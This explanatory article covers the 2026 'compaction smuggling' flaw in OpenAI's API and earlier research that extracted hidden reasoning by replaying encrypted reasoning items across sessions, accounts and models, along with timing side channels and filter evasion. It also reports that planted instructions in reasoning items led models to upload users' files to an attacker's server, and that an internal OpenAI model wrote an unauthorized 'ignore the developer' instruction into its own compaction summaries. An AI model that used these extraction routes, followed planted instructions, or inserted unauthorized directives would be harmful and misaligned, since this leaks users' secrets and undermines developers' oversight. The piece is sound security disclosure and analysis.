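# Compaction smuggling: the October 2026 flaw that exposed OpenAI's hidden model reasoning

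## What are hidden reasoning and context compaction?

On October 26, 2026, the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's API that had let Xint's researchers read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI withholds from users. The flaw was in context compaction, the feature that shortens long conversations. OpenAI had fixed it three days before the disclosure, according to Xint's own account, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026).

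An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one company's software accepts from other people's software. People who use ChatGPT don't deal with OpenAI's API directly, but developers use it to build products, such as a travel planner, on top of OpenAI's models. The developer's program sends text over the internet to OpenAI's server, which runs the model on that text and sends back the result, along with details such as how many tokens the exchange used. A token is the unit in which models read and write, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. It averages very roughly three quarters of an English word, and OpenAI bills by the token.

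### Reasoning that the customer pays for and cannot read

Before answering, a reasoning model writes text for itself, in which it breaks the problem down, tries approaches and drops the ones that fail. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The guide includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. OpenAI charges for reasoning as output, so a customer with that record would pay for all 1,186 tokens but could read only 162 of them.

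OpenAI does not give developers the trace. They can request a reasoning summary instead, though for the newest models OpenAI may ask to verify their organization first. In the guide's example, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary says, over several sentences, that the question is straightforward, that the capital is Paris, and that a hint of the city's charm might be nice but a clear and direct answer matters more. The answer itself is six words long. A summarizer produced the summary from the trace, and the reader can't tell how much it left out. The summary is easy to mistake for the trace because it is in the first person and reads like a train of thought.

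The trace leaves OpenAI's servers, but in a form that nobody outside can read. Along with the answer, the API returns an encrypted reasoning item, a long string of random-looking characters. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, noticed that these strings were longer when the model had thought harder, as one would expect if they contain the whole trace. Anthropic and Google send out similar blocks. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, point out that a trace is often much denser than the answer and may contain discarded hypotheses, tool output, and users' private data.

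One reason providers give for hiding all this is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Helen Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. The practice is legitimate in itself. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. It becomes adversarial distillation when the teacher's owner has not given permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the student may gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Traces contain the steps that led to an answer, including dead ends and self-corrections, so Becker considers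 them far better training data than final answers alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* makes much the same case and adds that a trace can reveal information the model kept out of its answer, which would be a reason to hide traces even if nobody trained on them.

### A conversation of two turns

Suppose a user types "Plan a trip to Kyoto" into a travel program that runs on a recent OpenAI model, and the program sends this to the API. On OpenAI's server, the model writes a reasoning trace, perhaps weighing the season against the number of days, and then an itinerary. The server encrypts the trace with a key that only OpenAI has and sends it back as a reasoning item along with the itinerary. The program shows the user the itinerary and stores the reasoning item, which the developer cannot read. If the developer has turned storage off, OpenAI's server keeps no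 copy of the conversation to continue from.

The user then types "Add two more days". The model has no memory of the earlier exchange about Kyoto. Each request is "independent and stateless", according to *conversation state*, another of OpenAI's developer guides, so the program resends the first message, the itinerary and the encrypted item along with the new message. The server then decrypts the item and places the old trace in the model's input beside the visible messages, so the model can build on its earlier reasoning about, say, which temples to leave out. The model writes a new trace and a longer itinerary, and the server encrypts the new trace and sends it to the program as a second item. If all goes as intended, neither trace leaves OpenAI's servers in plain text.

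Only GPT-5.6 and newer models offer the option to make reasoning from earlier turns available, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. With older OpenAI models, the item mattered mostly within a single turn. Suppose the model needs a weather forecast for Kyoto. It stops, asks the program to look one up, and continues when the forecast arrives. Each stop requires a separate request to the API, and without the trace the model would have to work out again why it needed the forecast. OpenAI therefore recommends sending the items back to improve results and save tokens.

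A stateless API keeps no record of the conversation, so the user's software must resend it each time. OpenAI also stores responses for 30 days by default, and a program can point to a stored response instead of resending the history. But some customers have a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI, so the model's reasoning has to be stored somewhere other than OpenAI's servers. Other developers want to manage the history themselves. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the stateless approach is also convenient for the provider, because it avoids the overhead of storage and because an item that works with several of the provider's models lets a conversation move between them without losing its reasoning.

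### What the encryption guarantees

An item stored on other people's computers needs protection against both reading and tampering, since otherwise a user could slip made-up reasoning into the model's input. Authenticated encryption provides both. It takes a secret key K, a number N that must never repeat under the same key, the plain text P, and associated data A, which it protects from changes but does not hide. It returns the encrypted text C and a tag T, a short string that depends on K, N, A and C. To decrypt, the server recomputes the tag and recovers P only if the result matches T. If someone has changed even one bit of N, A or C, the tags will not match (except with negligible probability) and the server rejects the item. Without K, nobody can read C or produce a valid tag for a forged item.

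Green checked this by altering the encrypted data, and the API returned an error each time. Panfilov and colleagues note that no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme as of July 2026, and Green calls his own diagram of OpenAI's format partly a guess.

A valid tag proves that the provider made the item and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the item belongs to the conversation where it appears. An exact copy of an encrypted item will therefore pass the check wherever the same key is in use. In May 2026 Green reported that he could move unaltered items between sessions and between accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He inferred that each company was probably using one global key for all its customers.

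The standard cryptographic remedy for this is context binding, which uses the associated data, A. When the server encrypts a trace, it can include the account, the conversation and the model in A. When an item comes back, the server fills in A from the request it is handling, not from anything in the item, so an item from another account fails the check just as a tampered one would. Tighter binding gives developers less freedom to switch models or trim the history. OpenAI has moved some way towards context binding. By November 2026, its API tied reasoning to the messages before it and dropped the reasoning if anyone edited those messages, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

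Even perfect binding leaves a gap, because the server has to decrypt the item for the model to use it. The model then has the plain text in its input, and whether any of it comes out again depends on the model's behavior and the provider's filters, not on the encryption. When OpenAI described a campaign to extract hidden reasoning in September 2026, it stressed that the operators had manipulated interactions with the models without breaking its encryption.

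### Compaction

Resending the whole conversation works well until the conversation gets long. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting input, reasoning and output. OpenAI's reference page for a recent model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

A growing history can be a problem for an agent, a model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a file reader or a web browser. Every file it opens and every error message it gets is added to the history. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 40 steps. Because each request includes the whole history, the program has by then sent 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) tokens, or 4.1 million. Pointing to a stored conversation does not avoid the charge, because OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens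 as input. At step 185, the history no longer fits into GPT-6 Astra's input limit.

Compaction gets around this by having a model shorten the conversation so that the work can continue. *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026), an earlier Xint post about a billing bug in the same feature, reports inputs of 100,000 to 272,000 tokens compacted to between 1,000 and 5,000, at most a twentieth of their original length. At the upper end, about 200,000 words, the length of a very long novel, are reduced to something between a short letter and a magazine article.

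A developer can request a compaction or let the server run one automatically once the conversation passes a chosen length. Either way, the program receives a compaction item, an encrypted block that it sends with later requests in place of the compacted history. OpenAI's compaction guide describes the item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. According to an earlier version of the documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while the item replaces the model's replies, its tool calls, their results and the encrypted reasoning. In the Kyoto conversation, both of the user's messages would therefore remain, and a single block would replace the two itineraries and the two traces.

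Compaction at such ratios must lose a good deal, and the developer cannot check what, because a compaction item is as unreadable as an encrypted reasoning item. OpenAI also does not document how it produces compaction items. Becker concludes from the public evidence that compaction is a specialized model run whose output comes back encrypted. If so, the model has hidden reasoning in plain text during compaction and writes down some version of it. The same is true of reasoning summaries, but a summary goes to the user as readable text, whereas a compaction item goes back to the API for a model to read. A compaction item is also a separate kind of item, so a rule about which models may receive encrypted reasoning items does not automatically cover it. Xint uses the term "compaction smuggling" for moving hidden reasoning to another model inside a compaction item.

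## How had researchers recovered hidden reasoning before Xint?

Xint built on two earlier pieces of work. In May 2026, Matthew Green showed that encrypted reasoning items still work outside the conversation they came from. In August, Panfilov and colleagues published a way to read them.

### Green's experiments

Green came to the subject by accident when he was configuring an agent to run on Anthropic's Claude and got an error message about a signature on the model's thinking. He wondered why anyone would sign it, spent a weekend on the question, and published *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* on May 29.

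Green could move items between sessions and accounts, and also from one OpenAI model to another, which is called cross-model replay. Anthropic's models "got fussy about this," he wrote. If the API accepts a moved item, that proves only that the server could decrypt it. The model might still ignore the contents, and in most of his trials nothing visible happened. But in one trial with GPT-5.5, the model evidently did read the moved reasoning. It had reasoned about a social security number in one session, and when Green put the encrypted item from that session into a new session on another account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it.

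When he asked a model to think about a secret but not reveal it, the model mostly complied, even after he had moved the item to a new session. He was still convinced that some wording would get the text out, but he couldn't prove it, and he published partly so that somebody else could try.

Green did extract secrets by another route, without decrypting anything. He gave a model a secret number, told it never to reveal the number, and got it to reason briefly when a given bit was 0 and at length when it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the length of the encrypted item and the response time each revealed the bit. He demonstrated this on a single byte, with ten trials for each of its eight bits. The method is far too slow for reading whole traces, and it works only on a secret that the attacker can get the model to reason about. Better encryption would not stop it, though,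 because the information is in how much the model reasons.

Green reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might change its documentation to warn developers. Panfilov and colleagues later attributed this answer to "the providers", but in Green's account only Anthropic gave it. Green mostly accepted Anthropic's decision, but he still advised both companies to stop items from working across sessions or accounts, so that they would fix the weakness before they saw any harm from it.

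Anthropic's answer was defensible in May. Green had shown that a moved item could influence a model and occasionally make it reveal something, but not that anyone could read an entire trace. By early July, Panfilov's group was reading entire traces from three companies' models.

### Why a cheaper model made the difference

The eight researchers, most of them at institutes in Tübingen, spent about $30,000 on API credits. Their paper is known as Stolen Thoughts, after its accompanying website. Panfilov and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary paying customer with no access to the provider's servers and no copy of the model. The attacker can work on items from their own questions to a model or on strangers' items, for example from logs that developers have put online.

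What the attacker can do depends on how freely the provider lets items move, and the paper distinguishes three degrees of freedom:

- Reuse across sessions means that a customer can reorder their own items or put them into a new conversation. This lets someone fabricate a history in which the model appears to have thought things it never thought in that conversation.
- Reuse across users means that an item from one customer's account also works in another's. Without it, a stranger's log would be useless to an attacker.
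- Reuse across models is the cross-model replay that Green had managed with OpenAI's items.

Cross-model replay was the most damaging method. To extract hidden reasoning directly from a company's best model, an attacker had to overcome the model's training to refuse such requests and then get past the provider's input and output filters. The company's smaller models, optimized for cost and speed, often protected hidden reasoning less well. As long as a smaller model accepted the larger one's items, an attacker could use the larger model to generate the reasoning and then get the smaller one to write out the reasoning it received as input.

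The encryption worked as designed. Nobody had asked the large model to reveal anything, so its training to refuse was never triggered. Monitoring only the requests to the large model would also have missed the extraction. The extracted text was usually about as long as the hidden original, judging by the API's token counts.

The researchers also used moved items for two purposes besides copying a model's reasoning. One was to extract harmful information. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 a question about car theft, worded so that the visible answer contained only sensible advice for carmakers while the trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Developers train models to keep such material out of their answers, but they hesitate to train it out of the reasoning, because the model may then learn to write traces that no longer show what it is doing. A provider that takes this approach relies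 on the trace staying hidden. The example is mild, and the paper presents it only as a proof of concept.

The other was to plant instructions. The researchers had o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, reason about an order to back up every PowerPoint file to an outside server. They gave the resulting item to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with an unrelated request for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol treated the item as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the server. In a longer test, the researchers planted an instruction near the end of a recorded research run. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the run, it kept uploading its notes to the attacker's server.

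This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. A careful user or a monitoring program can sometimes spot planted text, but here only the provider can decrypt the item that contains it. The danger is limited to people who resume someone else's shared or published session.

### How the three providers differed in July 2026

Google had the fewest restrictions. Every Gemini model that Panfilov and colleagues tested accepted reasoning from every other.

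Claude Fable 5 could read reasoning items from Anthropic's other models, and those models could read one another's, but none of them could read items from Fable 5. A cheaper Claude model therefore couldn't be used to reveal Fable 5's reasoning. Anthropic could evidently confine reasoning to the model that produced it, but among the models in the test, it had done so only for Fable 5.

OpenAI's restrictions depended on a model's generation. GPT-5 accepted only its own reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models accepted reasoning from older models, but only other GPT-5.6 models accepted theirs. This kept their reasoning away from OpenAI's older models, which were presumably easier to trick into revealing it. But the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, all accepted one another's reasoning, so the reasoning of Sol, the most capable, was only as well protected as that of Luna, the least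 capable.

Luna was considerably more resistant than Claude Haiku 4.5, its counterpart at Anthropic. In the group's main test, a single fixed approach got Haiku to write out reasoning from all the other Claude models. With Luna, the researchers had to vary their approach from item to item and try repeatedly. Becker concludes that OpenAI was the hardest of the three to attack, which seems right in terms of effort, but with enough attempts the group also recovered traces from Sol, Terra and Luna.

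Green had found roughly the opposite in May, when OpenAI's items moved between models and Anthropic's were harder to move. Neither source explains the difference. The two tests did not cover the same models, and either company may have changed its rules in between. No provider documented its rules, so researchers could find out the current ones only by testing.

### What public logs gave away

Some developers and researchers publish complete records of their agents' sessions, often so that others can reproduce the work. These records usually contain everything the agent exchanged with the API, including the encrypted reasoning items. Panfilov's group collected records of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code, datasets and models. The sessions came from Claude, GPT and Gemini models and contained 315,320 encrypted items. The group decoded them all and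 had a language model flag any that seemed to contain private information.

The model flagged 1,028 items, or 0.3%, as sensitive. They came from 328 sessions (4.9%), an average of about three per session. These counts depend on the model's judgment, and the researchers used whatever sessions they could find, so 4.9% is not an estimate for agent logs in general. They expect a higher rate in private logs, because agents that run locally or inside a company's service are more likely to handle sensitive information than agents whose logs are published. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

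The paper gives several totals for what was in these traces. According to the abstract, the group recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials (passwords, keys and other data that give access to an account or system). Both figures include items from benchmark sessions, in which models take standardized tests. One benchmark, ClawBench, gives the model an invented person's name, passport details and payment card for tasks such as booking a flight. If a trace repeats the invented card number, that counts towards the 367.

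The group recovered 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys from genuine users. These 126 credentials are more than two thirds of the 182 it found. The personal information is harder to divide by source, but the group lists 30 personal email addresses, 130 names and 36 postal addresses from genuine users, and notes that the benchmarks account for much of the rest. It also counts 912 distinct private items from all sources, 704 of them from genuine users. The total of 912 apparently includes a category that the abstract leaves out.

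Of those 704 items, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the same log, where anyone could have read them without decrypting anything. The API flaw therefore exposed 64 items, one in eleven, that were otherwise hidden. This is far fewer than the numbers in the abstract, but the people affected by these 64 had the least chance of protecting themselves.

The researchers suggest two ways a secret could end up only in the hidden reasoning. The model may have brought it in from its memory of earlier conversations, so that it never appeared in the log as text. Or the user may have removed it from the visible text before publishing the log, without knowing that the hidden reasoning held a copy. Asking the agent to remove secrets could also expose them, because a model has to find a password before removing it and tends to write it down in the process. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex,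 an OpenAI programming model, was preparing a repository for release on GitHub. In its hidden reasoning, it listed the API keys it needed to delete, and the list was published with the log.

Nobody outside the provider could have cleaned such a log properly. A user can search the visible text for passwords and names, but has no key to decrypt the encrypted reasoning items and cannot cut a line out of one, because the server rejects any item that has been changed. The only option left is to delete every item, which also removes the reasoning needed to resume the session. Few people would have thought to do this anyway, since the items look like meaningless characters and were encrypted so that nobody could read them. In a web summary published by the security company Snyk, which took part in the research, Panfilov and colleagues advise people to strip out all reasoning items before sharing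 a log. They advise anyone who has already shared one to regard everything the model reasoned about as disclosed.

### The August fixes

Before publishing, the group reported its findings to the model providers, Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. This time all three providers took the report seriously. They acknowledged it, and by August the attack no longer worked on any of them. On August 11, Green added a note to his post saying that a group of researchers had turned his idea into "a real working attack."

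Others had also found it. OpenAI later described a campaign and dated its earliest extraction activity to the first week of July, about when Panfilov's group was running its own tests.

The published descriptions of the fixes do not quite agree. The summary by Panfilov and colleagues describes stricter checks, such as making an item valid only in the conversation, and for the model, that produced it. That would be close to textbook context binding. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI fixed a bug that had let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another, which also suggests that the fix tied data to its conversation. Becker describes a narrower fix, saying that OpenAI's August measures only stopped a different model from using the reasoning.

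The summary covers three companies in one sentence and offers its description as an example, so it may not apply to OpenAI. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would not share more details for security reasons. Becker's description is probably the most reliable for OpenAI's API, because he and his colleagues kept testing the API after the fix. In August they also tried the Stolen Thoughts attack, and it no longer produced the reasoning trace.

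## What did Xint report, and how did OpenAI respond?

Xint found a way around OpenAI's August fix before the month ended. The company sells software that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in its customers' applications, and it is connected with the security firm Theori. Its own agents run on OpenAI's API and compact their conversations there. Xint found two flaws in compaction in August, and Tim Becker wrote both reports.

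| | GhostCompact | Compaction smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Found | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| What a user could get | Work by OpenAI's models at a fraction of the price | The text of hidden reasoning |
| Fixed | September 21 | October 23 |
| Published | October 8 | October 26 |
| Reward | $600 | $6,000 |

Xint published each report after OpenAI had fixed the flaw, as is usual in security research. Becker gives only the month of discovery, so the exact delays are unknown, but GhostCompact stayed open for at least three weeks after Xint found it, and compaction smuggling for at least seven. OpenAI fixed the second flaw on a Friday, and Xint published its report the following Monday.

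### GhostCompact

Xint's researchers noticed the first flaw while switching the company's agents to automatic compaction, because some of these compactions cost almost nothing. When a developer requests a compaction separately, OpenAI charges for it like any other request, both for the history that goes in and for the compaction item that comes out.

They ran a controlled test with an input of about 200,000 tokens, changing only what the model did after the compaction. When the model wrote a message, OpenAI billed 200,749 input tokens. When it called a tool, OpenAI billed 300, because the API counted only the tokens that came after the compaction. The customer received the complete compaction item either way. The discount appeared with inputs of every size, and OpenAI's usage records for the whole organization confirmed it.

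Other customers probably got the error too. An agent usually calls a tool right after a compaction, so Becker expects the error occurred regularly in ordinary use. Most agent software has automatic compaction off by default, but a few popular tools, including OpenClaw, have it on.

Xint calculated that, for long conversations, the error made a compaction 20 to 200 times cheaper than a separate request for the same thing. OpenAI's loss would have been modest if compaction could only shorten conversations, but Becker's team found that the step was "highly steerable". A caller could give the model another task to do with the input, and the model would put the result into the compaction item. The caller couldn't read the item, but a cheap model could read it and write out its contents.

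As a demonstration, Xint built a program that searched entire codebases for security flaws in this way, at an average of one-fortieth of the usual cost. The program found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including one in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. The model was therefore doing difficult work well during compaction.

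GhostCompact had already shown that callers could largely decide what went into a compaction item, and that a different model could read the item back to them. OpenAI's September 21 fix corrected the billing but evidently still allowed both, since compaction smuggling depended on them and remained possible until October 23.

Xint's October 8 post publicly described both properties 15 days before OpenAI fixed the second flaw. The post does not mention hidden reasoning, but a reader who also knew the Stolen Thoughts paper could have made the connection. Holding the post back until OpenAI had dealt with both flaws would have been safer. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026), nobody knows whether anyone else used the method before the fix.

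### Why the August rule did not cover compaction

As Becker describes it, the August rule was a direct response to the attack by Panfilov and colleagues. It prevented models from using each other's reasoning, but a model could still use its own.

The rule allowed compaction in Xint's test because GPT-5.6 Sol both produced the reasoning and ran the compaction, so the server was decrypting Sol's reasoning and giving it back to Sol. OpenAI could hardly have forbidden this without damaging the feature, since a model cannot condense text it isn't given.

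The compaction step then followed the caller's instructions about what to keep, even when the caller wanted the reasoning itself. Its output was a compaction item, which OpenAI's other models still accepted. The August rule applied only to reasoning that arrived in a reasoning item, so a second model could receive the same text in a compaction item and write it out.

An archive might forbid visitors to take documents home but let them take summaries written by an archivist. This protects the documents only if the archivist really summarizes. If the archivist will copy out a whole document for anyone who asks, visitors can leave with the contents of the entire archive, and guards checking for originals won't catch them.

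Computer scientists call this kind of flaw a confused deputy: a user gets a program to misuse access that the user does not have. Here the compaction step could read reasoning that was hidden from the customer, and the customer could influence what that step wrote.

Developers may want to influence what compaction keeps, because a programming agent needs to remember file names and a travel planner needs dates. They may also find it convenient to continue a compacted conversation on a cheaper model. The leak depended on both options. If the compaction step had ignored the caller's requests about what to keep, the item would have held an ordinary summary, with most of the detail gone. If Sol had been the only model able to read the item, an attacker would have had to persuade Sol to reveal its own reasoning, which its training was meant to prevent.

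The new route was easier in one respect than the one OpenAI had closed, because OpenAI's older models accepted compaction items but not reasoning items. Panfilov's group had needed the less compliant Luna to read Sol's reasoning items. Xint gave Sol's compaction items to the much older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and according to Becker, both repeated the contents without trouble.

OpenAI also had a set of classifiers that check whether requests and outputs comply with its usage policies, but Xint got past those too.

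It is easy to see how OpenAI could have missed this in August. The Stolen Thoughts paper described moving reasoning items between models, and OpenAI blocked that. Finding the second route would have required listing every feature that reads decrypted reasoning and checking where its output could go. Xint had just been working on compaction for other reasons, so it was well placed to notice.

### What OpenAI did

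According to Xint, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, deployed a fix and paid Xint $6,000. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, noted that Xint's post contained no statement from OpenAI and that Infosecurity Magazine had asked OpenAI for comment. Still, there is little reason to doubt Xint's account, because OpenAI could easily have contradicted a false claim about a fix or a payment, and Xint would have had a lot to lose by making one.

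Becker calls the fix "undisclosed", and without details customers can't judge how thorough it was. OpenAI may have limited what callers can tell the compaction step to do, stopped compaction items from moving between models, improved its filters, or done some combination of these. OpenAI had also kept the details of its August fix private. According to The Hacker News, developers did not have to change their own software.

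The fix took longer than the one for GhostCompact, counting from the month of discovery. That could be because the billing error had an obvious fix, which was to charge for the tokens, whereas any restriction on compaction risks breaking something developers rely on. Xint may also have reported the two flaws at different times.

OpenAI published its next long statement on protecting reasoning, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on November 20. In it, the company describes its approach as a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports the statement's main figures, which come from OpenAI's internal tests. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also now checks whether the text a model sends to outside tools contains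 its reasoning.

O'Shei's summary mentions neither Xint nor compaction, so it is unclear whether the tests included anything like compaction smuggling. GPT-6 Astra was already out when Xint published its report, but Xint had tested only the older Sol. OpenAI's own testers could get reasoning out of Astra 54% of the time, which suggests that compaction was not the only weak point that autumn.

### The reward, and Green's experience in May

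OpenAI runs two bug bounty programs. The older one covers conventional security vulnerabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI raised that program's top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025).

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Its scope includes model outputs that reveal "proprietary information related to reasoning" and flaws that expose other proprietary information. The safety program pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the maximum, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps for addressing it. OpenAI decides the amount in each case and may pass reports between the two programs.

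The $6,000 payment is 80% of the maximum in the safety program but only 6% of the maximum in the security program. OpenAI probably paid it under the safety program, whose wording fits compaction smuggling almost exactly, and so probably considered the report close to the most serious kind. But the report arguably belongs in the security program, since the safety program's rules say that reports about unauthorized access to data should go there.

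Even the maximum payout is small given the importance OpenAI attaches to the subject. Its November statement has a section on the national security implications of adversarial distillation. Panfilov's group spent about four times as much on API credits alone as the safety program would pay for a perfect report. Someone who found such a flaw and cared only about money might make more by selling or using it.

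OpenAI was much less receptive to Matthew Green in May. Green had little to show from moved items beyond a single number, which OpenAI could not reproduce, whereas Xint had readable reasoning and a method that worked. This explains more of the difference than the written rules do, because the safety program had already listed leaks of reasoning for two months by May.

OpenAI's situation had also changed since May, when the theft of reasoning through the API was mostly a theoretical worry. By the time OpenAI fixed the compaction flaw, Panfilov's group had shown that such theft was possible with three companies' models, and OpenAI itself had described a campaign to carry it out. Xint was also reporting a flaw in a fix that OpenAI had just made, which is harder to dismiss than a new kind of problem.

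Green had advised providers to tie items to their session and account. If a provider had done this, and extended it to compaction items, both later attacks would have been harder, although a customer working inside a single session might still have carried them out.

### How the press told it

SecurityWeek was the first to cover the flaw, on the day Xint published. Its headline, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), is about a possible consequence. Nobody in China is known to have been involved, and the only people known to have extracted reasoning through the flaw were Xint's researchers, from their own requests. The more careful summary under the headline attributes the finding to Xint and says the flaw could "potentially" have made it cheaper to distill a rival model.

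Xint had encouraged this reading. The subtitle of Becker's post states that the flaw "allowed for the large-scale distillation of state of the art models", and the post refers to both the campaign that OpenAI had disrupted and Anthropic's report of seven distillation campaigns by labs in China. Xint sells security products and had an interest in making the flaw sound important. It claimed that somebody could have used the flaw for distillation but, as Mascellino observed, did not report training any model on the reasoning it extracted.

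The next day, The Hacker News published the fullest account and the one most careful about limits. It said that Xint had tested a single model, did not claim to be able to reach other users' reasoning, and could not prove the text was word for word what the model had written. It mentioned the Chinese campaigns only near the end and said none had any known connection with compaction smuggling. It called Xint's work a demonstration, not an attack seen in the wild. It explained the link with GhostCompact but left out the billing error that had made GhostCompact worth reporting.

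Mascellino's article for Infosecurity Magazine appeared the same day and is shorter. Like Becker's summary, it says the researchers extracted reasoning from OpenAI's "frontier models", although they tested only Sol. It does not mention GhostCompact or the doubt about whether the extracted text was exact. On its own, the article makes the finding seem somewhat broader and more certain than it was.

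Mascellino also described a separate problem with compaction, which The Hacker News did not mention. OpenAI had reported it in September, after noticing it while training an unreleased internal model. In rare cases, the model had written unauthorized instructions into its own compaction summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. This problem did not involve outsiders or stolen reasoning, but both problems arise because a model can write almost anything into the text that replaces a conversation.

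## How strong is the evidence, and how far did the flaw reach?

Xint asked for a copy of Sol's reasoning and got a text that looks like one, but its researchers never saw the original, so they could not compare the two. A model that can write almost anything into a compaction item can also make mistakes when it copies its reasoning there.

### The test

All the reasoning in Xint's test came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were randomly generated mathematics and algorithm puzzles, though Becker says that any task would have worked. Random puzzles make better evidence than well-known ones because a model could write a convincing solution to a famous problem from memory. It can't have memorized numbers that Xint had only just generated, so if the recovered text contains the right numbers, they came from the session.

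Becker's example is a small version of a problem from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The solver gets a list of numbers, forms every group of three consecutive numbers, and counts the pairs of groups that differ in exactly one position. Judging by the recovered text, the list was 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 4, 1, 3, which gives six groups and 15 pairs to compare. The text lists the six groups, starts comparing them, and ends up with the correct four pairs.

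The text does not read like a solution written for a customer. It begins "We need solve. Need enumerate triples positions" and leaves out most articles. Near the end, it contains a doubt about how to interpret the definition, a decision to use the likelier reading, and a reminder to explain the answer.

Developers can choose how much effort a reasoning model puts into a task, and more effort usually means a longer trace. The method worked at every setting Xint tried, from the lowest to the highest. This matters because the long traces from hard problems are probably the ones most worth stealing. But the result doesn't show how often the method worked, and it would still hold if the method had succeeded in only one of ten attempts at each setting.

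### One check for two copying steps

Before Xint could read the reasoning, Sol copied it during compaction, and then GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o copied it again when writing out the compaction item. Either step could have changed the text, because a language model copies text by generating it again, one token at a time.

Xint checked the second step by giving the same item to both of the older models, and they returned the same text. The Hacker News concludes that this rules out mistakes in the copying step but leaves open whether the compaction reworded the reasoning. That seems right. Two models are unlikely to make the same mistakes when copying a few hundred words, but both started from what Sol had written during compaction, so accurate copies would include any rewording Sol had introduced.

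Xint acknowledges this and does not claim to have proved that the text matches Sol's reasoning word for word. Compaction is meant to shorten text, so Sol might have dropped a repetition or an abandoned attempt. It might also have corrected the grammar or added a step to make the argument clearer.

A bigger problem was that Sol might solve the puzzle again instead of using the old reasoning. To guard against this, Xint gave the compaction step the reasoning trace without the puzzle. Sol could still have worked out the puzzle from the trace, which contains all six groups and the rule for comparing them. But it would have had to read the trace to do so, and copying it would have been less work.

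The style of the text is also evidence against heavy rewriting, because a model that was tidying it up would have added the missing articles first. Panfilov and colleagues found the same clipped English when they decoded reasoning from GPT-5, in a passage that opens "We need need comply", with the doubled word intact. They report that this hard-to-read reasoning seems more common in GPT models, including Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. They also say it resembles oddities that Bronson Schoen and colleagues described in a 2025 paper written with OpenAI staff, who can read the original reasoning. The style is not conclusive evidence, because Sol also ran the compaction and might have written new text in the same style.

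A reader could still see how Sol approached the puzzle if a few words were changed or a sentence were missing, but a thief looking for a password would need every character.

### What the token counts can show

Becker gives these counts for the example run:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Sol's reasoning item | 405 |
| Compaction item | 612 |
| Output of each older model | 609 |

The last two numbers are nearly equal, so the second copying step lost almost nothing. The jump from 405 to 612 looks more suspicious, because a faithful copy should be as long as the original and this one is about 50% longer.

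The likely reason is that Xint had Sol write the text in an altered layout, which the researchers later reversed. The software that divides text into tokens is built for ordinary writing and tends to break unusual layouts into more and smaller pieces, so the same words can take many more tokens.

The counts make an ordinary summary unlikely, because a summary would be shorter than the trace, but they can't show that the copy is complete. The layout could easily have hidden the loss of a tenth of the reasoning, and an added sentence would barely change the total. The example is also only about 300 words long. Sol's traces on hard problems can be many times longer, which leaves more chances to skip or reword something.

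Panfilov and colleagues compared lengths more fairly. They gave models 120 Codeforces programming problems and recorded how many reasoning tokens the API reported for each answer. They then sent each recovered trace as ordinary input to the model that had produced it and recorded the API's token count. Both counts therefore used the same model's way of dividing text into tokens. The group treated the API's counts as exact because providers charge by them.

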